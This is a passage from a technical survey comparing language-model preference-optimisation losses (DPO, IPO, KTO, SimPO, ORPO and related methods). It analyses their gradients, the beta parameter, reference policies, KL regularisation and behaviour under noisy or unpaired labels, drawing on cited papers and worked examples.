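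RPO also extends to more than two answers per prompt and to answers sampled during training. In that setting, one version of the squared distance has the same gradient as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an online reinforcement-learning algorithm of the kind DPO was meant to replace.

In RPO, both distances are zero exactly when beta times the margin equals the target. If they use the same finite target and the policy can match it on every pair, they have the same minimiser despite their different formulas. The difference between DPO and IPO on the 70% pair thus depends on their targets as well as the shapes of their curves.

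The two distances gave different results in practice, even though they share a minimiser. When Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model offline on pairs, it beat its SFT starting point on 69.1% of held-out prompts with the KL distance and on 63.3% with the squared distance. They tuned each separately, so the two runs may also have had different optima.

Sun and colleagues do not derive KTO or ORPO from RPO. They include SimPO only without its offset, and with a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to the answer's length. They concede that this reference isn't a valid probability distribution. It would be valid for one constant of proportionality, $-\log V$, which gives the uniform policy. The more serious mismatch is that such a reference subtracts a multiple of the length from the log-probability, whereas SimPO divides by the length. The two give the same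 margins, up to scale, only for answers of equal length.

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, instead replace the reference policy with a general prior $\zeta$, which can be any distribution over answers, and otherwise repeat the DPO derivation. They motivate this with a result from information theory. If $\zeta$ is optimised as well, the average KL penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and answers, which measures how much an answer reveals about its prompt. This result requires the prior to be the same for all prompts. DPO's reference policy and the other priors they use depend on the prompt, and such a prior could be set equal to the policy, which would reduce the penalty to zero. The mutual-information argument is therefore separate from the unification.

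With a fixed prior the unification is sound. It covers a DPO variant that penalises length (the prior is the reference policy reweighted by length) and an iterative one in which the previous round's policy serves as the reference. However, five of the eight priors on their list contain the policy that is being trained. For SimPO the prior is

$$\zeta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/|y|}\;e^{\pm\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

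with a plus sign for chosen answers and a minus sign for rejected ones. Substituting it into the DPO loss does return the SimPO loss. But the derivation of the optimal policy holds the prior fixed, and this one changes at every training step, so the formula carries over and the account of its minimiser does not. The prior also has to know which answer won, so Tutunov and colleagues must assume that no answer wins one comparison and loses another.

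If the prior is allowed to depend on the policy, the framework excludes almost nothing. For any score $g$, choosing $\zeta=\pi_\theta\,e^{-g/\beta}$ makes $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\zeta)$ equal to $g$, so every pairwise logistic loss, including ORPO's preference term, counts as a special case of DPO. Tutunov and colleagues also show that optimising the prior together with the policy can only lower the loss, but a prior that shifts probability from chosen to rejected answers does this without any change to the model. They report no experiments, leave ORPO to future work, and do not include KTO among their eight methods.

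*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a January 2026 survey by two independent researchers (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), makes the broadest claim. It classifies methods by their preference model, by how they limit drift from the reference policy, and by whether the data are collected in advance or during training. This is useful as a classification, and the last criterion matters for minimisers. The survey reports that, to reach the optimum, offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data that cover the answers of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's answers. The three-answer example above is a small case of what goes wrong without such coverage.

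Raheja and Pochhi also claim that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO are special cases of one objective, which they call ΨPO. Their formula is the GPO loss with $\Psi$ in place of $f$. They credit it to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, whose $\Psi$ instead acts on the probability that one answer beats another. Their theorem listing the special cases includes only DPO, IPO and SLiC. SimPO fits the formula only after a change of score, and ORPO needs both that change and an added SFT term. KTO doesn't fit at all, because its loss is pointwise and the formula depends only on the margin.

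## Gradients: how beta and the reference policy make training steps alike

Few training runs reach the minimum of their loss, so a method's effect depends heavily on the steps it takes. A training step moves each weight against the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Losses with different formulas and minimisers can have nearly the same gradient for much of a run. KTO doesn't fit the pairwise formulas, but its first step can be the same as DPO's.

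### The gradient of the DPO loss

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$. The margin contains four log-probabilities. The two that come from the reference policy are fixed numbers, so they have no gradient, and only the policy's own two remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\;\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

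The bracketed term sets the direction of the step, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference policy affects only the weight $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the pair counts. The weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero. It falls towards 0 the more strongly the policy favours the chosen answer compared with the reference, and rises towards 1 if the policy favours that answer less than the reference does.

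Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, rewrite the loss so that the reference policy's contribution is a single constant for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),\qquad \alpha=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ were 1 for every pair, the loss would not depend on the reference policy. If the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability 50 higher than the rejected one, $\alpha$ is 148 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 1.16 at $\beta=0.003$.

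### The first step

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every margin is zero. A loss from the GPO family has the gradient $\beta f'(\beta m_\theta)\nabla_\theta m_\theta$ on a pair, which at the start is $\beta f'(0)\nabla_\theta m_\theta$. The factor $\beta f'(0)$ is the same for every pair, so it comes out of the average over the dataset. The initial gradients of all losses in the family therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size, whatever the data and however noisy the labels. The slope $f'(0)$ is −1/2 for the logistic function (DPO), −1 for the hinge (SLiC), −2 for the square (IPO) and −1/4 for the Savage loss.

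In IPO's original form, the slope at the start of training is $-1/\tau$, so a smaller $\tau$ gives a larger gradient. DPO's starting slope is $-\beta/2$, so its gradient shrinks with $\beta$. With both parameters at 0.01, IPO's first gradient is 20,000 times as large as DPO's.

KTO joins this group under certain conditions. At the start all scores are zero, and so is the reference point $z_0$, both in theory and in the estimate that the software computes. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero. With $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$, a desirable answer thus contributes $-\frac{\beta}{4}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the gradient and an undesirable one contributes $+\frac{\beta}{4}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. If the data consist of pairs split into single answers, the two contributions add up to

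$$-\frac{\beta}{4}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

This is DPO's gradient at the first step, with $\beta/4$ in place of $\beta/2$. The match requires balanced data and equal weights. With $\lambda_D=1.5$, the chosen answer gets 1.5 times the weight of the rejected one, so the step is DPO's plus some ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The match holds over the whole dataset but not necessarily in each batch, because shuffling single answers can put a pair's two answers in different batches.

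### What Adam does to the constant

With plain gradient descent, a gradient 20,000 times as long would mean a step 20,000 times as long. But most people train language models with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. A constant that multiplies the whole loss cancels because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. On the first step the ratio is +1 or −1 for every weight, so only the sign of each gradient matters. With the same learning rate and examples, DPO, IPO and KTO would then change the model almost identically.

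The cancellation isn't exact. Adam adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters when the gradients are also tiny. Most training recipes also clip gradients before Adam processes them. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, shorten any gradient whose length exceeds 2. A large constant makes clipping more frequent, which changes the relative weight of different batches. A constant that multiplies only part of a loss doesn't cancel at all. ORPO's $\lambda$ multiplies the preference term but not the SFT term, so it changes the direction of the step.

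Adam also cancels some of the slowdown meant to restrain DPO. If every pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient becomes ten times smaller, but Adam's averages soon adjust and restore the old step size. Gorbatovski and colleagues use a decay rate of 0.95 for the squared gradient, so its average mostly reflects about the last 20 steps. Falling weights still matter when they fall unevenly, because the pairs that the model has not yet learned then dominate the average. The run as a whole comes to a halt mostly because of the learning-rate schedule, which declines linearly in their recipe.

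### Why a small beta prolongs the likeness

After the first step the margins spread out, and the losses begin to differ. How soon they differ depends on $\beta$, because the weight is a function of $\beta$ times the margin. The table shows this weight for DPO, $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$.

| Margin | $\beta=0.003$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
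| 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |

A margin of 50 takes only a small change per token. If both answers have 300 tokens, the margin reaches 50 when each token of the chosen answer becomes about 9% more likely than under the reference and each token of the rejected answer about 8% less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO has practically stopped training on such a pair, while at $\beta=0.003$ the pair still has 93% of its initial weight.

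For small $\beta m_\theta$ the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,m_\theta+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,m_\theta^2$$

In the linear term, the reference policy only adds a constant, which doesn't affect training. It first affects training through the quadratic term, which shrinks with the square of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, the reference policy therefore has almost no effect on DPO's training steps, although training usually still starts from it.

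The same is easier to see in IPO. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, expand the square in the IPO loss and drop the constants, which leaves

$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\,m_\theta^2$$

The reference policy appears only in the term with $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, minimizing the loss simply makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO's slope changes even more slowly near the start. At $\beta=0.003$ and a score 50 above $z_0$, the slope of its logistic function is 0.249, compared with 0.25 when the score equals $z_0$. The slope of the hinge loss stays constant until the margin reaches $1/\beta$.

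Calandriello and colleagues also tested IPO and DPO on a summarisation task, with parameter values from 0.1 to 10. The two performed very similarly at small values, but IPO's results declined much faster at larger ones. The formulas predict this pattern, but the runs were online (the model wrote new answers during training), so the result is only indirect evidence about offline training.

The learning rate interacts with these effects because it determines how fast the margins grow. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot model quality against the learning rate divided by $\beta$, and for each method the curve looks much the same for models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, apart from small shifts. A high learning rate and a small $\beta$ both let the policy drift further, so the ratio is a sensible rough measure of drift. But two runs with the same ratio aren't equivalent. Under Adam, doubling both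 the learning rate and $\beta$ makes the margins grow about twice as fast at first and $\beta m_\theta$ four times as fast, so the weights fall much earlier.

### What ORPO needs for the same step

ORPO as published doesn't take DPO's first step, because its SFT term pushes the chosen answer up separately. Suppose one removes this term and adds a $\beta$ inside the logistic function, as Gorbatovski and colleagues do. With $o_w$ and $o_l$ for the log-odds of the two answers, and $P_w$ and $P_l$ for their length-normalised probabilities, the gradient is

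$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(o_w-o_l)\big)\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|\,(1-P_w)}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|\,(1-P_l)}\right]$$

The bracket differs from DPO's only in the two denominators. If the two answers have similar lengths and per-token probabilities, the denominators are nearly equal and can be factored out. They must also be similar from pair to pair, or some pairs will count more than others. Real data can be far from meeting these conditions. For example, if the chosen answer has 300 tokens and a per-token probability of 0.5, and the rejected answer has 150 tokens and a per-token probability of 0.4, the rejected answer's gradient gets 1.7 times the weight of the chosen answer's, whereas DPO always weights the two equally.

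ORPO's weight in front of the bracket should also be close to 0.5. ORPO has no reference policy, so its margins don't start at zero, but they are small because its score is per-token. In the ten-token example from the derivations, the log-odds differ by 0.30. With $\beta=0.5$ the weight is 0.46, the same as DPO's at a margin of 50 and $\beta=0.003$. Even the original ORPO, with $\beta=1$, has a weight of 0.43 on this pair.

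Gorbatovski and colleagues write that ORPO "aggressively" improves the odds ratio as $\beta$ approaches zero. The gradient shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, so this description fits only because Adam restores the step size. A large $\beta$ holds DPO near the reference policy, since the weights drop sharply as soon as the margins become positive. It doesn't hold ORPO there, because pairs that the starting model misranks have weights close to 1 from the start. This may be why Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, with a high $\beta$, DPO runs stay at a KL divergence near zero but ORPO runs don't.

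### Why beta values are not comparable

As the loss formulas showed, $\beta$ multiplies a sum of log-probabilities in DPO, a per-token average in SimPO and log-odds in the modified ORPO, while in IPO it sets the target margin. (Adam's two decay rates, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, have nothing to do with any of these.)

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate together for each method. They used Reddit posts for summarisation, UltraFeedback (a preference dataset of varied instructions) and a set of maths problems. These are the values of $\beta$ that worked best:

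| Task and model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ORPO with added $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.005 |

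For the Llama 8B model, SimPO's best $\beta$ (1.0) is more than 300 times DPO's (0.003), mostly because SimPO averages log-probability over the tokens in an answer and DPO sums it. For a 300-token answer, SimPO's 1.0 is equivalent to about 0.0033 in DPO's units. ORPO also averages over tokens but uses log-odds, which change faster than log-probabilities. At a per-token probability of 0.5 they change twice as fast, so ORPO's 0.5 also converts to about 0.0033.

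The derivations showed that, near the reference policy, IPO needs only a quarter of DPO's $\beta$ to regularise equally strongly. In all six rows, IPO's best $\beta$ is within a factor of 2.5 of a quarter of DPO's, about as close as one could expect from a coarse grid. This suggests that tuning brings DPO and IPO to roughly the same strength of regularisation.

The conversion doesn't work on the maths problems, where ORPO did best with beta values of 0.001 and 0.005, far below those that correspond to DPO's 0.1 and 0.05. With beta this small, ORPO's weights stay at almost exactly 0.5 throughout training, while DPO's can fall substantially.

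A good $\beta$ for one task does not carry over to another either, even with the same method. DPO's best $\beta$ ranges from 0.003 to 0.1. In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues found the best results at a $\beta$ of about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most others. Their learning rates were 10 to 100 times those of Gorbatovski and colleagues and their runs lasted 20,000 steps, so they may have needed a larger $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the reference. A comparison that trains several methods at one shared $\beta$ therefore favours whichever method that value suits best.

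### Whether beta controls KL divergence

DPO's derivation links $\beta$ to KL divergence only at the optimum, and Tang and colleagues ask what restrains the policy on the way there. They expand a smooth GPO loss around a margin of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta m_\theta)\big]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[m_\theta]+\frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_\theta^2\big]$$

The middle term rewards larger margins, since $f'(0)$ is negative, and the last term penalises them. The last term is the only regularisation at this order. Its strength relative to the middle term depends on $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$, which is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss. KTO has no quadratic term when $z_0=0$, because the logistic function has no curvature at zero.

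The penalty $\mathbb{E}[m_\theta^2]$ is an average over the answers in the dataset, while KL divergence is an average over the answers that the current policy would write. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the squared margin would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence if one drew both answers of each pair from the current policy and held the sampling fixed while differentiating. Offline training doesn't sample from the policy, so the penalty doesn't measure changes in the probabilities of answers that are missing from the data.

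In the earlier example with three answers, raters had compared only the first two. The policies (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) and (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) have the same margin between those two answers, and so the same offline penalty, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.07 and 1.15.

Tang and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which the policy is the reference distribution shifted sideways. The offline penalty has several local minima, some far from a shift of zero, so lowering the penalty step by step can leave the policy stuck far from the reference.

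Language models usually start training at the reference policy, which helps the offline penalty track the KL divergence. When Tang and colleagues measured both while training a summarisation model, they rose together as long as $\beta$ was large and the policy stayed close to its starting point. With a small $\beta$, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL divergence poorly. Even where the two rose together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 while the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3.2. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the KL divergence varies more and is hard to control through the penalty. It does vary more in absolute terms, but both quantities span a factor of about 100, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

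A second experiment tested the effect of $\beta$ directly. Tang and colleagues relabelled a summarisation dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which also served as the judge. They trained much smaller models with six losses and many values of $\beta$, and evaluated each run every 2,000 steps. Quality rose with KL divergence and then fell, and all six losses peaked at similar levels of quality and KL divergence.

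A run with one $\beta$ could often reach the same KL divergence as a run with a neighbouring $\beta$ by training for longer or shorter. This worked less well at the extremes. With the logistic loss, a $\beta$ of 0.01 soon took the policy too far from its starting point, and a $\beta$ of 100 kept it too close to reach the best results.

$\beta$ influences KL divergence, but so do the number of steps and the learning rate. At small $\beta$, the choice of loss made little difference to the median KL divergence. At large $\beta$, the squared loss and its truncated version kept the policy closest to its starting point, followed by the hinge loss, while the logistic, exponential and Savage losses allowed the most drift. The quadratic approximation can't fully explain this order, since it gives the exponential and squared losses the same regularisation. The shape of the loss curve far from zero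 also matters. The squared loss reduces a margin that exceeds the target, while the exponential loss keeps increasing it with a steadily weaker push.

### One-sided labels and early stopping

The strongest theoretical objection to relying on $\beta$ comes from the paper that introduced IPO. When one answer in a pair always wins, DPO has no finite optimum at any $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer limits the margin on that pair. As Calandriello and colleagues recount, the IPO paper also points out that DPO loses some regularisation by having no separate reward model. If reward model training is stopped early, the rewards stay finite even for one-sided pairs, and the KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference.

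Tang and colleagues reproduce the problem with three answers. The first always beats the other two, and the second always beats the third. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. At $\beta=1$, the logistic loss drives the policy towards writing only the first answer. The squared loss, in GPO's form, is lowest when the policy gives the first answer a probability of 56%.

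In practice, DPO rarely gets close to an infinite margin. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, with the gradient of the margin held constant, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising $\beta m_\theta$ from 0 to 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 5. Adam weakens this slowdown, but most runs are short. Gorbatovski and colleagues train for one epoch on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128, so the model sees each pair once in about 480 steps. The margin on a given pair then depends more on what the model has learned from other pairs than on that pair's one-sided label.

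Tang and colleagues also reply that real preferences are almost never unanimous. This is true of raters, but most datasets record only one label per pair. So the disagreement can restrain DPO only if similar pairs have opposite labels and the model treats those pairs alike.

Long runs can go wrong in ways that can't be seen from the margin. Yan and colleagues trained a small network with DPO on four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. At first the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the chosen answers became less likely too, and the probability lost by the chosen and rejected answers went to the two unseen ones.

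Yan and colleagues explain this by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The gradient for the rejected answer is larger than that for the chosen one by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes rare. But the gradients with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite, as in DPO's formula above, so the imbalance alone doesn't explain why the chosen answer's probability declines. The other part of their explanation, that chosen and rejected answers share many tokens and patterns, must account for much of the decline.

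### The choice of reference policy

The results about the first step all assume that the reference policy is the model that training starts from. With any other reference, the initial margins are not all zero and the pairs have unequal weights. Suppose the initial margins range from −50 to 50. At $\beta=0.1$ the weights range from 0.993 to 0.007, so the reference largely determines which pairs the model learns from. At $\beta=0.003$ they range only from 0.54 to 0.46, so changing the reference policy would make little difference.

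In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that DPO is sensitive to the strength of the KL constraint, and that a stronger model can serve as a better reference, but only if it resembles the model in training. The weights suggest that this may be because a dissimilar reference produces large initial margins that reflect differences in style between the two models as much as differences in answer quality.

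The reference policy can also change during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025), Gorbatovski and colleagues update it either by blending in the policy's weights or by replacing it with a copy of the policy at intervals. They report that this reduces the loss of quality that usually comes with moving far from the starting model. Each full replacement resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, as at the first step of DPO. The penalty then applies to the distance from a recent version of the policy, so it no longer limits the total distance from the SFT model.

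Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object to the way DPO uses any fixed reference policy. If the reference is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, training should improve the policy on the poor prompts without changing it on the good ones. They prove, under mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO, IPO and the rest of GPO can do this. If the minimiser improves on the poor prompts, it must move away from the ideal policy on the good ones.

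At the reference policy every margin is zero, and the DPO loss has a nonzero gradient there unless preferences are evenly split. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, and the reference policy already produces the two answers in that ratio. DPO's optimum produces the preferred answer 84% of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Someone who wants the model to reflect the spread of human preferences will see this shift as a fault, but it is intended under RLHF's objective, which is to earn more reward than the reference policy does.

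In the 2026 experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, a reference policy mainly improved stability. Methods with a reference were less likely to deteriorate when the learning rate was high relative to $\beta$, but each method's best result after tuning did not depend on having a reference policy.

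## Derivations and simulations: what still separates KTO and ORPO from DPO

On balanced pairs, KTO's first training step matches DPO's only because every score starts at zero. Once training has moved the scores, KTO's updates depend on whether the two answers to a prompt both score high or both score low, which doesn't affect DPO's updates. ORPO as published differs from DPO from the first step because of its SFT term.

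### Shifting every score for a prompt

Suppose one adds the same small number to the scores of all answers to one prompt. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pairwise loss has the form $\phi(s_w-s_l)$ and a pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(s_w)+\psi_-(s_l)$. The loss changes at a rate equal to the sum of its derivatives with respect to the two scores:

$$\text{pairwise: }\ \phi'(s_w-s_l)-\phi'(s_w-s_l)=0,\qquad \text{pointwise: }\ \psi_+'(s_w)+\psi_-'(s_l)$$

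The pairwise sum is zero for every pair, so it is also zero over all of a prompt's pairs, even if some answers occur in several pairs. The pointwise sum is zero only for particular combinations of scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove both results and give the example of ASFT, whose two derivatives cancel only when $\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)=1$.

Because probabilities must sum to one, a language model can't raise the scores of all possible answers, but it can raise or lower the scores of the few answers in the dataset by shifting probability from or to the others. In the earlier three-answer example, moving from the first policy, (0.56, 0.24, 0.20), to the second, (0.07, 0.03, 0.90), lowers the scores of both rated answers by 2.08. At $\beta=1$ the DPO loss is 0.61 for both policies, while the KTO loss with $z_0=0$, summed over the two answers in a comparison, is 0.92 for the first and 0.97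 for the second. KTO therefore favours the first policy, which still gives most of its probability to the rated answers.

The reference point $z_0$ doesn't remove this sensitivity. In practice, all examples in a small batch share one estimate of it. In a batch of four, shifting all scores for one prompt moves the estimate by at most a quarter of the shift.

The consequences show up in the gradient of the KTO loss with respect to a score $s$, which has size $\beta\lambda_y\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u=\beta(s-z_0)$. The table compares how strongly DPO and KTO push on each answer when $z_0=0$ and $\beta$, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are all 1.

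| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | DPO, both answers | KTO, chosen | KTO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The first three pairs have a margin of 2, so DPO treats them alike. KTO pushes harder on the answer whose score is closer to $z_0$. When both scores are above $z_0$, it mostly lowers the rejected answer's score, and when both are below, it mostly raises the chosen answer's. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of $z_0$. *AMaPO* (2025), which compares the gradients of several preference losses, accordingly treats $z_0$, where KTO's push is strongest, as KTO's margin.

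In the last row, the model ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. DPO's gradient weight is near its maximum, while KTO's is near zero.

With $\beta=0.1$, scores have to be ten times as large to produce the same contrasts. A score of 30 on a 300-token answer means each token is about 10% more likely than under the reference policy, so a training run can plausibly reach it. With a much smaller $\beta$, training may not reach the scores required, and KTO's two pushes then stay nearly equal throughout.

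### Where KTO's loss is smallest

Suppose that raters label an answer good with probability $q$ and bad otherwise. With $z_0$ fixed and both weights at 1, the expected KTO loss on this answer is

$$q\,\big[1-\sigma(u)\big]+(1-q)\,\big[1-\sigma(-u)\big]=q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(u)$$

This loss is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so its minimum lies at one of the ends. With equal weights, the loss falls as the score rises towards infinity if $q$ is above one half, and as the score drops towards minus infinity if $q$ is below one half. At exactly one half, the loss is flat. Unequal weights move the threshold to $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. With $\lambda_D=1.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$, for example, KTO raises the score of any answer that more than 40% of raters like.

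DPO's best margin, by contrast, is finite whenever raters disagree. In the earlier example of a 70% preference between two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, DPO's optimum at $\beta=1$ produces the preferred answer 70% of the time, while KTO's produces it every time. A moving $z_0$ doesn't change this, because KTO sends no gradient through $z_0$, so it affects the size of each example's gradient but never its direction. The gap is narrower in practice, since at $\beta=0.1$ DPO's optimum produces the preferred answer 99.98% of the time.

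KTO's extreme optimum comes from the shape of its loss curve and has little to do with the loss being pointwise. Replacing $1-\sigma(u)$ with $-\log\sigma(u)$ gives a pointwise loss whose minimum is at $\sigma(u)=q$, a finite score. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this replacement when training a Mistral-based 7B model on UltraFeedback. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, close to DPO's 40.0% and 44.1%. This suggests that the original curve, which flattens out for badly misranked answers as well as for well-ranked ones, accounts for much of KTO's lead over DPO in that experiment. However, all the models used DPO's default learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times higher, so tuning each method separately might change these results.

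### Noisy and contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer some theory for why KTO might do better than DPO on the same pairs. They state in Proposition 4.1 that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient tends to zero as its score moves far from $z_0$ in either direction, if the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They argue that if an answer labelled good has a very low score, the label may be wrong, and ignoring the example avoids fitting noise.

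But the loss does not distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one that is hard for the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs. They expect DPO to do better on data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better otherwise. The proposition supports this advice only if mislabelled examples end up with extreme scores.

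Theorem 4.3 is about contradictory labels. A share $p$ of raters, more than half, prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. If the reference policy favours $b$ strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy still writes $b$ more often than $a$. The condition is

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}>\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p=0.7$, $\beta=1$ and reference probabilities of 0.2 for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$, DPO's optimum assigns $a$ a probability of only 37%. At $\beta=0.1$, $b$ stays more likely than $a$ only if the reference favours it by a factor of more than about 4,800. That is a gap of 8.5 in log-probability, which is unremarkable between two answers of several hundred tokens.

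For KTO, the theorem states that a training step makes $a$ more likely relative to $b$. The proof assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers, that $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$, and that $z_0$ stays fixed during the step.

The comparison is uneven because it matches DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's next step. DPO's steps from the reference policy also raise the probability of $a$, in the example from 20% to 37%. They stop there because going further would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. KTO has no such stopping point. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the majority should always prevail, and Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves point out that this principle conflicts with many theories of fairness.

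They also describe the result as protection against intransitive feedback, but the theorem only covers disagreement about a single pair. In a true cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, every answer wins as often as it loses, so both methods leave the policy at the reference.

Theorem 4.2 is a form of the shift argument. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences and the optimal RLHF policy unchanged, but it changes the values in KTO's objective if $z_0$ is fixed. A model can therefore fit the preferences perfectly without maximising those values. The theorem gives no reason to think that maximising them produces better answers.

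### Learning without pairs

The clearest practical difference is that KTO doesn't need paired answers, while DPO and the preference term in ORPO do. ORPO's SFT term could use good answers alone, but that would be plain SFT. KTO can also learn from data with far more bad answers than good ones, or the reverse.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much imbalance KTO tolerates by randomly discarding good answers before training Llama 7B. When they discarded 90%, leaving most bad answers without a paired good one, they set $\lambda_D=13.33$ and $\lambda_U=1$ to compensate. The model still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs. The best weighted ratio of good to bad answers seems to depend on the data. It was 4:3 on subsamples from three older preference datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

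When the data is so imbalanced that it contains no bad answers, KTO's gradient is an SFT gradient with a weight on each answer that shrinks once the answer's score is well above $z_0$. In a test of this case, KTO averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks at $\beta=0.1$ and 29.6 at $\beta=0.01$, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same answers. So KTO needs some bad answers to do much that SFT can't.

This flexibility makes KTO sensitive to shifts in the scores. Without a second answer to the same prompt, KTO can't cancel the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation. It subtracts $z_0$ instead, which corrects for the average level of the scores but not for the level that suits each prompt. If the reference policy already answers a prompt well nearly every time, a good answer should have a score near zero under the RLHF objective, since there is little to improve, but KTO still pushes the score up.

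### Likelihood displacement

Insensitivity to shifts also has a drawback, because a loss that depends only on the margin, as DPO's does, can fall while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the chosen answers' average log-probability even though training has reduced the loss. It is benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

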